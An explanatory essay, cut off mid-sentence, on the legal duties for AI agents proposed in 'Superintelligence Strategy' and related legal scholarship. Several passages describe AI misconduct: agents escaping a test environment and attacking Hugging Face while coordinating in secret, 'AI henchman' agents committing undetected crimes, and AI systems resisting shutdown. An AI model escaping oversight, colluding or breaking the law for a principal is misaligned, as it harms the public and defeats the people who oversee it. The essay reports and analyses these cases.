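# Legal duties for AI agents in "Superintelligence Strategy"

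## The strategy paper and the legal ideas it borrows

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is a policy paper about artificial intelligence and national security. Most of it concerns how states should handle superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. A few pages discuss how AI agents should behave. These are AI systems that take actions toward a goal, such as buying, writing software or negotiating, with little step-by-step instruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that they have three duties taken from human law: to take reasonable care toward the public, not to lie, and to be loyal to the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts.

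Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data for AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues posted the long text, which they call the expert version, on 7 March 2025 and a revision on 14 April. There is also a shorter paper.

The legal proposal takes up about three pages of the expert version, and the paper's promoters said little about it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* gave legal frameworks for agents one sentence, as did the summary in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post in which Hendrycks announced the paper to AI safety researchers. His added commentary in the post covers chip security, superweapons and the case against a government crash programme to build superintelligence, but not the duties.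 Readers who replied argued about sabotage and the paper's tone. Few published reactions address the duties directly, so most of the useful argument comes from legal scholars writing about similar ideas.

### Why rules for agents come under competitiveness

"Superintelligence Strategy" has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence relies on the threat that if a state tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by strikes on data centres. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Governments would track high-end chips and guard the weights of advanced models (the numbers that make up a trained system), and companies would build in safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness means making a country stronger through AI. For this, the paper calls for AI in the armed forces, domestic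 chip factories in case Taiwan is invaded, political stability during rapid automation, and legal frameworks for AI agents.

*Superintelligence Strategy* includes rules about honesty and care for AI agents because its other measures address different threats. Deterrence concerns rival states and nonproliferation concerns terrorists, so neither covers the ordinary case in which a law-abiding company uses an agent that cheats a customer or damages somebody's property. Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent that kind of harm. They also hold that national security depends on economic strength, which will depend increasingly on how well a country adopts AI. Heavy restrictions on agents might protect the public but weaken the country, so they look for constraints that prevent harm at little cost to the economy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence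 Strategy paper* places more emphasis on national competition, listing legal frameworks for agents beside chip manufacturing as ways to keep the United States in the lead.

This reasoning does not determine how strict the rules should be. Someone who accepts all of it could still want tighter or looser restrictions than the paper proposes, depending on how dangerous they think agents are and how burdensome they think caution is.

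In a table that outlines its position, "Superintelligence Strategy" places "the spirit of the law" between two alternatives it rejects: existing law alone and over-cautious AI. If existing law were the only limit on an agent that sells used cars for a dealer, the agent might tell a buyer that a repaired wreck had never been in an accident, because it is unclear whether a ban on fraud applies to a statement that no human made or knew about (as the last part of this section explains). An over-cautious agent might refuse to sell the car at all because any buyer could crash it. An agent that kept to the spirit of the law would sell the car and tell the buyer about the accident. The middle position is hard to object to in this example, but it is harder to apply when reasonable people disagree about what the spirit of a law is.

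Another table lists fiduciary duties, the legal term for duties of loyalty, together with AI forecasts as the response to a gradual erosion of human control. For example, a firm might let agents handle its purchasing, then its hiring, then much of its planning, until its managers are approving decisions they no longer understand. Duties of loyalty could slow this process because a loyal agent has to keep its principal informed, and managers who know what an agent is doing and why can still stop it. Forecasts would help by giving people a better idea of where a decision leads before they make it.

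A duty of loyalty may not help much here. It protects a principal who wants to stay in charge, but managers who are happy to give up control will not read an agent's reports, even if it reports faithfully every week. Competition may also push a whole industry to delegate more than any one firm would have chosen, and an agent's loyalty to its own firm does not prevent that.

### The vocabulary, by way of a used car

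Hendrycks and colleagues explain several of their legal terms, though briefly. The purchase of a second-hand car is enough to illustrate all of them.

A *duty*, in law, is something a person must do or must not do, and someone else can go to a court or an authority if that person fails. Some duties come from a contract, such as a seller's duty to hand over a car once the buyer has paid. Others exist even between strangers, and breaching one of these is usually a *tort*, a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. A mechanic who leaves wheel nuts loose commits a tort against a cyclist knocked down by the runaway wheel, even though the two had no agreement.

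A court decides whether the mechanic was at fault by asking whether the mechanic took *reasonable care*, meaning the caution a reasonable person would use in similar circumstances to avoid foreseeable harm. A mechanic who tightened the nuts and checked them took reasonable care, and would not be at fault if one gave way because of a hidden crack that an X-ray would have shown. The court mainly compares what the mechanic did with what a sensible mechanic would have done, so good intentions are not much of a defence.

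A *fiduciary duty* is a stricter legal duty to act loyally for someone else, without self-dealing, and to keep that person informed. Suppose the buyer knows nothing about cars and hires a broker to find one. If the broker steers her to a particular dealer in return for a secret commission, he has breached his fiduciary duty, even if the car is good. The dealer owes her no such duty. He may not defraud her, but he is free to pursue his own profit and need not tell her that another dealer charges less.

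Criminal lawyers divide most offences into an *actus reus*, the prohibited act, and a *mens rea*, the state of mind that many laws also require. In car theft, the act is driving away in another person's car. A woman who does this because she mistakes it for her own car, which is the same model and parked in the next space, lacks the required state of mind and has not committed theft. Some offences require no particular state of mind. In many places, a speeding driver has to pay the fine whether or not she knew she was speeding.

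*Liability* is legal responsibility for harm, and courts usually enforce it by making someone pay. The person who pays may not be the person who did the damage. If the mechanic was at work, the garage that employs him will normally have to compensate the cyclist. The garage can owe that money because it is a *legal person*, an entity with both legal rights and legal duties. Humans and companies are both legal persons. The garage can own tools, sue a customer who does not pay, and be sued. The car in its workshop and the software in that car can do none of these things. In theory, an entity could have legal duties without legal rights, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a proposed class of "legal actors" of this kind.

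### Why current law does not plainly bind software

All of these terms assume that there is a person who owes the duty, does the act or pays the damages. In *Law-Following AI*, a law review article that argues for designing AI agents to obey the law, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) examine apparent exceptions to this assumption. Companies have duties, but governments regulate them by regulating the people through whom they act. A court can hear a case against a thing, but its judgment settles people's claims to that thing. Animals act but cannot break the law. In 2014, a New York appeals court considering whether a chimpanzee could count as a person reasoned that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or be held legally accountable for their actions. Premodern courts did put animals on trial, a practice that O'Keefe and colleagues say mystifies people today. Now, a person bitten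 by a dog makes a claim against its owner.

Like the dog, an AI system cannot be liable for anything, because it has no legal status at present, as Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025) reported. In July 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales, the independent body that reviews the law there, published a discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, to draw attention to the problems this creates. The commissioners fear "liability gaps", cases where an autonomous system causes harm and no human or company is legally responsible for it.

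Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, illustrates how easily an agent can get into legal trouble. A start-up founder uses several AI agents instead of hiring staff. One scrapes websites for market research, another searches patent databases for prototype ideas, and a third writes growth forecasts to show investors. After the founder's first instructions, nobody supervises them. The research agent may have violated the websites' terms of service, the prototype may infringe someone's patent, and the forecasts may be optimistic enough to count as fraudulent misrepresentation. Lawyers would know how to approach these acts if employees had committed them. Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, concludes that such agents are subjects of law "de facto", meaning that they comply with the law or violate it in their behaviour, whatever their formal status.

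The forecasts are the hardest part of the example because fraud depends on a state of mind. The person who made the false statement must usually have known it was false, or at least not have cared whether it was. Here the founder never saw the calculation, and courts have no settled way of finding knowledge or intent in software. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that laws on intent "do not straightforwardly cover AI". Under the existing fraud rule, the prohibited act may have taken place at the start-up without anyone having the required state of mind. A duty of reasonable care is easier to apply in this respect because a court can compare an agent's conduct with a standard without examining its inner states, though it must still identify who owed the duty.

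The duty of loyalty is harder to apply to AI agents than the shared word "agent" suggests. The *Restatement of Agency*, a reference work that American courts often consult, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship between two persons, one of whom agrees to act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes that definition and notes an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents in this legal sense. They are not persons, and it is hard to say what their consent would amount to. In law, then, an AI agent that shops for a car is more like the buyer's tool than her broker. The loyalty that a broker owes from the moment he takes the job does not arise automatically when she switches on the software. Somebody would have to create it by statute, by contract or through the way the developer builds the system.

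Applying existing rules to software word for word would not solve everything either. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, point out that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI systems do them at far greater speed or scale. Their example is the financial market, where large numbers of capable agents could learn to get around controls designed to stop human traders from manipulating it. Lawmakers never prohibited this conduct because no human could have done it. This is the best support in the legal literature for the table that treats existing law alone as insufficient. But it also means that an agent looking for the spirit of a law would sometimes have to guess what legislators would have said about a situation they never imagined.

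Two recent state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, refer to the risk that a model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. With this wording, lawmakers can describe the act without deciding whether a machine can commit a crime. Both statutes place their duties on the companies that develop the models.

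A person harmed by an agent can still often sue the company that built it or the business that used it, and the Law Commission said that gaps "could emerge", not that they are already common. The commissioners raised legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical option" but, according to MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI’s impact on law, potential remedies* (2025), found current systems too simple to warrant it. They proposed no reforms. If the car buyer's shopping agent steers her to a dealer who secretly pays its developer, she may well have a claim against the developer under consumer law or the terms of service. But she cannot currently claim that the agent itself was disloyal, as she could with a human broker.

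## The three duties and the institutions meant to support them

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that societies can constrain AI agents without first agreeing on a moral theory, just as they forbade murder and fraud without one. It builds on the observation that people who disagree about abortion, meat-eating and how much the rich owe the poor still live under the same laws, because the law mostly prohibits the worst conduct and leaves the rest of ethics alone. Developers would hold agents to a few duties that courts already know how to apply to people, rather than having to work out the correct values and train them into a machine.

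Legal duties are appealing partly because a developer who tries to give an agent good values has to choose whose values to use, and the choice will look partisan to somebody. Law has at least gone through a legislature or a court. But a legal minimum works tolerably well among humans because most of them behave better than the law requires. For example, a passer-by who could lawfully ignore a lost child will usually stop to help. An agent that did only what the law demanded would lack this extra decency, and it is not obvious that the three duties would supply it.

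### Prohibiting the act, whatever the intent

Because mens rea is hard to establish in software, Hendrycks and colleagues would prohibit the act even where the law also requires intent. Suppose a company tells an agent to clear out its old cloud storage, and the agent deletes another firm's files because the two accounts have similar names. A human employee who made this mistake would probably have committed no crime, since she did not mean to destroy anybody else's data. The agent would still have done something prohibited, so its developer has a reason to make it check who owns the files.

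Such a rule would be harsh for people. Courts consider intent in criminal cases largely to avoid punishing people for accidents. The strictness is easier to defend for software, which is not imprisoned, and its main drawback is some extra caution.

But the approach does not work for every offence. Buying fertiliser to make a bomb is a crime, but the purchase may look identical to a lawful one. A rule about the act alone would have to forbid both or allow both. An agent that handles orders for a farm supplier needs another way to tell the customers apart, which in this proposal has to come from the duty of reasonable care.

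### What each duty requires

An agent owes *reasonable care* to the public, so it has to avoid foreseeable legal harm, such as injury or damage to property. Offence does not count as legal harm, so an agent may write a harsh restaurant review that upsets the chef, provided the facts are right. Without this limit, the duty could easily produce the over-cautious AI that Hendrycks and colleagues reject.

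What counts as reasonable also depends on who is asking. An agent can tell a pest-control firm which poison kills rats fastest, but if a man asks the same question after spending an hour describing how much he hates his wife, the agent can foresee harm. The fertiliser supplier's agent can use the same kind of evidence. Such evidence is fallible, because a poisoner may get his answer by claiming to work in pest control. An agent that insisted on checking would have to collect personal information from many harmless customers.

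The duty *not to lie* is stricter for AI agents than for humans, whom the law punishes for lying only in particular settings, such as testimony, contracts and advertising. A man selling his car may say that he will not take less than $5,000 when he would happily take $4,500, and courts rarely treat that as fraud. An agent selling the car could not say this, but it could still bargain hard by declining to reveal the owner's lowest price, because "Superintelligence Strategy" allows silence and strategic omission. The paper also allows puffery, which is vague praise ("a lovely little car") that no sensible buyer takes as a statement of fact.

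This duty has two remaining difficulties. First, a lie is usually a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so the duty brings back the question about states of mind that the rule on prohibited acts was supposed to avoid, and researchers can test an AI system's beliefs only indirectly. Second, a half-truth can be accurate and still mislead, as when a seller says "It passed its last inspection" about a car that developed a serious fault the week after. Courts often treat half-truths as misrepresentation when people tell them. If an agent's honesty rule permits strategic omission, it could be less strict than human law here, and the ban on prohibited acts would have to cover the omissions that the honesty rule allows.

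*Loyalty* requires the agent to serve its principal as faithfully and openly as a human broker would. An agent that books the wrong flight, for example, should tell the principal before they reach the airport. The right to silence therefore applies only toward outsiders, not toward the principal.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave everything else to the market. Companies could sell agents that are chatty or curt, prudish or crude, and customers would choose. Governments then wouldn't have to decide how an agent should talk. But competition will also affect how agents behave near the limits of the duties, because people with something to hide will prefer an agent that discloses as little as the rules permit.

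### Selling a car with faulty brakes

Suppose a man is using an AI agent to sell his ten-year-old hatchback. A garage has told him that the brakes are failing. He tells the agent this, and adds that he would rather the buyer didn't know.

The honesty rule is easy to apply. The agent may not advertise faulty brakes as "in good order." If a buyer asks about the brakes, it may decline to answer, which would make a sensible buyer suspicious. If nobody asks, it may praise the paintwork and not mention the brakes, because leaving something out does not count as lying.

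The duty of reasonable care is more demanding. The agent knows the brakes are failing, which could kill the buyer or a pedestrian. A reasonable seller would warn the buyer, repair the car or sell it for scrap, so staying silent may well breach this duty even though it satisfies the honesty rule. How clear the breach is depends partly on local law. Britain makes it an offence to sell an unroadworthy car for use on the road, while many American states let private sellers sell cars "as is". If only the air conditioning were faulty, silence would probably satisfy both duties, because nobody would be likely to get hurt.

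Loyalty requires the agent to seek a good price, report every offer to the owner and warn him that hiding the fault could land him in court. It also gives the agent a reason to follow his instruction to keep quiet. Hendrycks and colleagues do not rank the duties, so they do not resolve this conflict. The natural reading is that care should prevail, because a human broker's loyalty does not oblige him to help a client break the law, and a duty to the public would offer little protection if any principal could waive it.

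Even then, the agent could either warn the buyer against the owner's wishes or refuse to go on with the sale. Refusing keeps the owner's confidence, but he can then sell the car himself, and the buyer is no safer. A developer would have to choose between these options, and developers could reasonably disagree.

If the owner instead tells the agent that the brakes are new, and the agent repeats this in good faith, the agent has not lied. It may still have been careless, for example if it had access to the owner's email and had read the garage's report that morning.

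### Identity, insurance and other supports

These duties do little for an injured buyer who cannot find out who was behind the agent. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose giving agents IDs that tie them to legal entities backed by humans. They do not want AI systems to have rights or to be directly accountable, so each ID has to lead to a person or company that can be held accountable.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare this kind of link to a licence plate. Someone verifies the identity of a person or company, then attaches it to an agent or to what the agent does. A trusted intermediary could keep the name from the public and release it for a lawsuit, much as a vehicle registry does. Ordinary logins already provide this link in some cases. A bank, for example, can attribute what an agent does in an account to the account holder. But many websites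 identify users only by pseudonyms, and Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for two agents that deal with each other directly. People can also strip identifying labels from an agent's output.

The proposal relies on trade to get agents registered. Agents with IDs would refuse to deal with agents without them, which would then struggle to buy or rent anything. Web browsers similarly warn users about sites without a secure connection. The system would be hard to start. As Chan and colleagues point out, IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, and a business that refused unregistered agents while most agents were unregistered would mainly lose customers.

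Hendrycks and colleagues list several further institutions, which are easiest to understand in the case of the hatchback:

- Insurance would compensate the buyer for an accident, and the insurer could charge more for agents that cause many claims.
- An action firewall, which checks what an agent is about to do and can block it, might hold up the sale until an inspection report arrives.
- A human oversight service would supply a person to review the sale.
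- A reputation record would show the buyer how the agent's earlier sales had turned out.
- Collateral would be money that the seller's side puts up in advance and loses if the car proves dangerous.
- Mediation would give the two sides a cheap way to argue about whether it was.

Most of these depend on the IDs. Without them, an agent can escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name, and an insurer cannot price the risk of an agent it cannot identify. Collateral is the exception, since the buyer can collect it without learning who the seller was, so it may be the most practical of the six between strangers, at least for sales small enough that somebody will put up the money.

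In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister backed official "AI ID codes", which would show on whose behalf an agent acts, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible (Estonian Government, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026). *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) describes the design under discussion, in which a person would get an extra number, in the same format as the Estonian personal code but from a separate series, and could let any number of agents act through it. The number would identify the person but not which of their agents acted, so it would be more useful for a lawsuit than for a reputation record.

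The plan has since narrowed. The government originally meant to let companies register agents too, but Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reported in October that only individuals would be able to register them at first, with one agent each. Critics said even this could create security risks. The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026). Leaving out companies is a serious gap for the purposes of "Superintelligence Strategy", because businesses are likely to run many of the agents that buy, sell and negotiate.

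In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which concerns agents that shop, bank and manage accounts for consumers. His office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) explains that only agents registered with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, could use large online platforms, and that platforms could turn others away. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records for the user, and its provider would have to take reasonable measures to make it comply.

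The bill would create a duty close to the duty of loyalty in "Superintelligence Strategy", but it protects the user. The ban on foreseeable harm covers only the user, and the bill's summary contains no rule against lying to a seller. For harm to businesses and the government, the bill only tells the commission to develop proposals. The bill is still before a Senate committee.

Refusal to deal has begun without any law requiring it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that some banks now block agents run by other companies from customer accounts because they cannot tell what the customer authorised. This is cruder than what Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, since it also shuts out honest agents. Better identification would let the banks be more selective, but the engineers who write internet standards have not agreed on how to identify agents. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When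 We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) writes that the problem kept coming up at a San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, one of the main standards bodies. Flanagan also asks what identifying agents will reveal about the people who use them.

### Mowshowitz's questions

The most direct published reaction to the duties is a few paragraphs in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a long review by Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a newsletter about AI. He finds the chapter on competitiveness "somewhat tacked on". He acknowledges that the legal section is too brief to cover everything, then lists what he thinks is missing.

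He asks who pays when something goes wrong: the user, the developer or the company that deployed the agent. An ID helps the injured person find someone to hold responsible, but it does not settle how much that party owes. In their chapter on nonproliferation, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest treating developers as "presumptively partially responsible" for malicious use of their systems. A developer would be presumed to share the blame unless it could show otherwise. The presumption would apply if a criminal used an agent to break into a hospital's computers, but not if the car owner wanted the buyer to know about the brakes and his agent failed to pass the warning on.

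Hendrycks said a little more two weeks after the paper came out, in a podcast interview published by Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025). He objected to AI companies bearing no responsibility when users tell agents to harass or hack someone. He expected tort law to make the companies watch their agents more closely and to raise costs somewhat as they tried to shift the liability onto insurers. He thought safeguards for chatbots were cheap and their conflict with competitiveness overblown, but he accepted that agents could present a real trade-off between safety and releasing the technology quickly. He considered the restrictions reasonable if agents had to meet the reasonable person standard and act as fiduciaries.

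The interview makes it clearer that Hendrycks wants pressure on developers, but his examples again involve malicious instructions, and he does not explain how a court should divide an ordinary loss between developer and user. A year later, *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity systems for agents, found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous ones.

Mowshowitz also complains that the paper mentions mens rea without saying how to handle it, and that it ignores other legal obligations. This is a little unfair, since the rule on prohibited acts partly addresses both points. However, the rule only covers what the agent must not do, and leaves open whether an owner is guilty of fraud that his agent committed without his knowledge.

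His question about when an agent can bind a human, such as by signing a contract or making a payment, is harder to answer from the text. An ID shows that a principal exists, but not what the principal agreed to. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) draws on the law of agency because it already covers human agents who exceed their authority. If the car owner set a minimum of $4,000 and a human broker accepted $3,000, a court would ask what the owner had authorised, and often also what he had led the buyer to believe about the broker's authority. Courts could reason about AI agents by analogy.

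The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Warner's bill does not address when an agent legally binds its user, or who bears the loss when an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" picks one far more expensive than the user expected. The Estonian plan is more promising because a person could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a payment or spending up to a set amount. A seller who could check that limit would know whether the purchase was binding.

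Lastly, Mowshowitz asks what happens to an agent outside human control, whether or not somebody released it deliberately. The only suggestion he found was that other AI systems should not transact with it. That could slow down an agent that needed to rent computing power. It would have done little in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents did not need Hugging Face to transact with them, and they could work with each other. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, about 700 agents carried out the attack, and more than 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate it.

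## Whether the law should bind the agent or the people behind it

Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI agents "owe special obligations" to their principals and should take care not to harm the public, but that this approach does not give agents rights or "direct accountability". They may mean that the agent itself has a legal duty and somebody else pays when it breaches that duty. Or the duties may be a specification for developers, in which case "agents must not lie" is short for "developers must build agents that don't lie".

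The choice could decide who wins in court. Suppose the agent selling the hatchback wrongly tells the buyer that the brakes are fine, although its developer trained and tested it as well as anyone could. If the law only requires developers to take reasonable care, the injured buyer may get nothing from the developer, because it took that care. If the agent had its own duty and breached it, a court could make the developer or the owner pay, much as a garage pays for its mechanic's mistake however well it trained him.

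### Postponing rights for AI

Hendrycks and colleagues want to postpone any decision on AI rights and grant none "for the foreseeable future", largely because people can copy an agent in seconds but need decades to raise a human. AI systems with property and votes could therefore soon outnumber people. They do not expect greater intelligence to make AI systems kinder, since many intelligent people have behaved badly. They also doubt that anyone will soon establish whether AI systems are conscious, and would rather not grant rights in the meantime that later governments cannot take back.

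The argument about copying is a very strong reason not to give AI systems votes, because whoever owned the largest data centre could win any election. It is a weaker reason to deny them narrower rights. Protection from cruelty, which many countries give to animals, would not give the copies any power. Waiting to protect AI systems is also risky if they turn out to be conscious, since people may mistreat a very large number of them before anybody finds out.

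### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to treat AI agents as "legal actors", and argue that it can give them duties without first giving them rights. An entity is a legal actor if the law treats its actions as its own and gives it duties that those actions can breach. The law already separates rights from duties for young children, who have legal protections but few duties.

"Superintelligence Strategy" uses the example of a knife to answer the objection that agents are only tools. After a stabbing, we blame the attacker. But if the knife could notice that its user was about to commit murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

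A law-following agent serves its principal only within the law. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but treats breaking the law as one more risk to weigh. A henchman would avoid crimes likely to be discovered, because a lawsuit would hurt its principal. It could therefore look law-abiding until it found a profitable crime that was unlikely to be detected. O'Keefe and colleagues think there may be a market for AI henchmen.

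The case for law-following AI is strongest in government. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, imagine a president who orders an elite military unit to assassinate a rival. Human soldiers would have a duty to refuse, and the threat of prosecution would give them another reason to, but that threat would not deter an AI agent trained only to be loyal. Agents at the tax authority could also choose the president's critics for audits and leave no record of why. Lawsuits are a poor remedy because immunity doctrines protect governments and officials from many of them.

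O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if officials first show, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. They feel strongly about this for surveillance, prosecution, policing and prisons, but have no strong opinion about privately used agents, where police and civil courts can do more.

The law review article acknowledges comments from Hendrycks, and the two proposals have much in common, but they would prohibit different conduct. "Superintelligence Strategy" applies a few duties to every agent. Law-following AI draws on much more existing law, especially criminal, constitutional and basic tort law, but requires obedience mainly where the stakes are high. An agent that bluffs about its client's lowest price breaches the duty not to lie but probably breaks no existing law. An agent that audits the president's critics violates the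 constitution, but it may tell no lies, cause no injury that a tort or criminal court would recognise, and serve its principal perfectly.

O'Keefe and colleagues also say explicitly that an agent's loyalty ends where its principal's order is illegal, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave readers to infer. The proposals also differ on enforcement. The measures in "Superintelligence Strategy", such as IDs and insurance, mostly help people after an agent has caused harm. For the most dangerous uses, the law-following AI proposal would require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone switches it on.

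### Real duties or a comparison with humans

Since the law does not yet give AI agents duties, it is unclear what it would mean for one to break the law. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares two solutions. Suppose a shop's pricing agent agrees with a rival's agent to keep prices high. Under the *actual approach*, the agent has a legal duty not to fix prices and has broken competition law, just as a human manager would have. Under the *fictive approach*, the agent has no legal duties, and the court asks whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law.

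The fictive approach is attractive because it requires no new legal category and probably matches what people mean when they say that a chatbot infringed copyright. Lawyers already reason this way about a king who is immune from prosecution, since they can call his act unlawful by asking what would have happened to him without the immunity.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not use these terms, but their proposal looks more like the fictive approach, because the duty of reasonable care and the rule on prohibited acts both apply standards written for humans to an agent. However, a court applying the fictive approach to theft would have to decide what the imaginary human intended, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would disregard intent. And the duty not to lie cannot come from the fictive approach, because a human who told the same casual lie would not have broken the law.

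O'Keefe prefers the actual approach, mainly because agents may soon do things that no human could. They might copy themselves and delegate work to the copies, deal with hundreds of people at once, or erase their own memories. Jurors would struggle to judge whether a human who did these things was negligent.

The case of an agent that haggles with five hundred buyers at once is easier than it looks, because the agent resembles a company with five hundred salespeople, and courts judge companies all the time. There is no good human comparison for an agent that forgets the garage's brake report overnight because its developer wanted to save storage. But even if the law treated that agent as a legal actor, somebody would still have to write a standard for the jury on how much a careful agent should remember.

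O'Keefe also points out that the fictive approach cannot work for laws that apply only to AI, since no human could break them. This matters for the duty not to lie, but a legislature could forbid companies to deploy agents that lie, and then the courts would need neither approach. O'Keefe accepts that it may be possible to overcome the conceptual difficulties. He expects courts to develop more suitable rules if they can reason about AI systems directly instead of treating each case as if a human had acted.

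His remaining argument concerns employer-style liability, or *respondeat superior*. The garage pays for its mechanic's negligence because the mechanic committed a tort. An agent without duties cannot commit a tort, so its principal has none to answer for. O'Keefe concedes that courts could use the fictive approach here as well, though that would be an additional change to the law.

Rhode Island's H 5224, a 2025 bill that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, shows what such a change might look like. It would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some harms to third parties, without victims having to prove that the developer was careless. The test is whether the same conduct by an adult human of sound mind would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. Victims would get much of what employer-style liability offers without the model having any legal status. The actual approach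 may be neater, but this bill suggests that legislators can do without it.

### Whether a duty on the agent lets its developer off

Critics say that talk of AI agency hides the people who built the system. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that these people are creating and directing a new kind of actor, and that saying so describes their responsibilities more accurately. Developers and principals would have to ensure that their agents follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues see a greater danger in leaving a gap in the law, since a firm that replaced its bookkeeper with an AI agent might then escape duties that the bookkeeper had.

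This reply is convincing only if the law also specifies who pays. Otherwise, a company could argue that only its agent, which has no money, broke the law.

Another worry is that nobody can fairly find an agent in breach without hearing its side, so an agent with duties would need at least some procedural rights. This is manageable for now because the people who would have to pay have procedural rights and a strong incentive to defend what the agent did. It would be harder to manage if courts could order an agent's deletion and there were good evidence that the agent had interests.

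O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the precedent for giving someone legal duties but no rights is slavery, which they reject as a model for anything. They also ask whether a society could keep withholding rights from agents that had become important to its economy. O'Keefe sees it as an advantage that a government could more easily grant rights to an entity the law already recognised. Hendrycks and colleagues might see this as a reason to avoid the actual approach, since they fear a step that nobody can reverse.

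### Treating agents as tools

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, took the opposite view in 2024, before either proposal came out. In a Hyperdimensional newsletter post he called speculative, *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, he argued that nobody can design rules for AI agents from scratch because nobody can foresee the cases. He would instead rely on agency law, which judges have revised for centuries as unusual disputes arose. For example, courts have probably seen a case similar to one in which a hired furniture mover hits a car while stopping for packing tape and a lottery ticket.

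Ball would treat an agent as a tool and hold its user responsible for what it does, including crimes it commits on the user's behalf. The exception is an agent that goes wildly beyond its job, as defined by the user agreement, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request together. For example, an agent asked to book a flight would plainly exceed its instructions if it kidnapped an airline executive's son to get a ticket. For the many cases in between, such as a wrong date or an absurd fare, Ball accepts that the answer depends on the case. He would also create a special venue to hear these disputes.

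This view's main advantage is that it avoids drawing a line between tools and actors. Courts have already treated trading bots and web scrapers as their users' tools, and Ball asks what would make a newer system different. A trading bot can earn millions in a day but can't write a poem, so it is hard to say whether it or the newer system is more capable. People are also at fault if they use their car's cruise control carelessly, even though they don't understand how it works.

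But a user can often prevent a tool from doing harm, which is harder with agents because they are useful precisely when their users don't watch them. If the hatchback's owner tells his agent to disclose the faulty brakes and it doesn't, a rule that starts from the user's responsibility puts pressure on him, even though the agent's developer is much better placed to fix the problem. Case law is also slow, because judges wait for somebody to suffer harm and sue. By the time an appeal ends, the agent may be several generations out of date. And Ball's own solution relies on asking what an agent's "employment" covered, a question that doesn't arise with ordinary tools.

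### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein make a safety argument for AI rights. They consider future AI systems that are very capable and have goals that conflict with ours. The law would let people switch off or retrain such a system whenever they liked, so it could expect to lose everything it cared about if it stayed peaceful. People would know this and have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace.

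They propose to change the incentives by giving AI systems a few private-law rights. An AI system with contract rights could sell its work and sue if the buyer didn't pay. Property rights would let it keep the money, and the right to sue in tort would protect it from people who damaged what it owned. Each side would then gain from continuing to trade, and a fight would put those gains at risk. Hendrycks and colleagues want to wait because it is uncertain whether AI systems are conscious, but this argument does not depend on the answer. It also identifies a concrete benefit of granting rights, where Hendrycks and colleagues see only "ambiguous benefits".

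Property would also help with enforcement. A court could take damages from an agent that owned something, which would give the agent its own reason to obey the law.

An AI system that can own property can buy chips and run more copies of itself, which is the growth that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. Trade also keeps the peace only while each side has something the other wants and cannot easily take. If AI systems became powerful enough to seize what they wanted at little risk, a contract would give people little protection. Most of today's agents pursue tasks people set for them, so there may not yet be anyone to bargain with.

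### What legislators have done

Lawmakers have adopted the comparison with humans but kept the legal duties on companies, as in Rhode Island's bill and New York's RAISE Act, which is now law. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, used similar wording, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI took a related approach in its second draft, from 2024, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote. Developers of the riskiest models would have had to consider "lawlessness", meaning a tendency to act without reasonable regard to the legal duties of "similarly situated persons". This is close to the idea of a law-following agent, but under the draft the company would have assessed lawlessness as a hazard, and the model itself would have had no legal duties.

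The proposals in the US Congress also bind companies:

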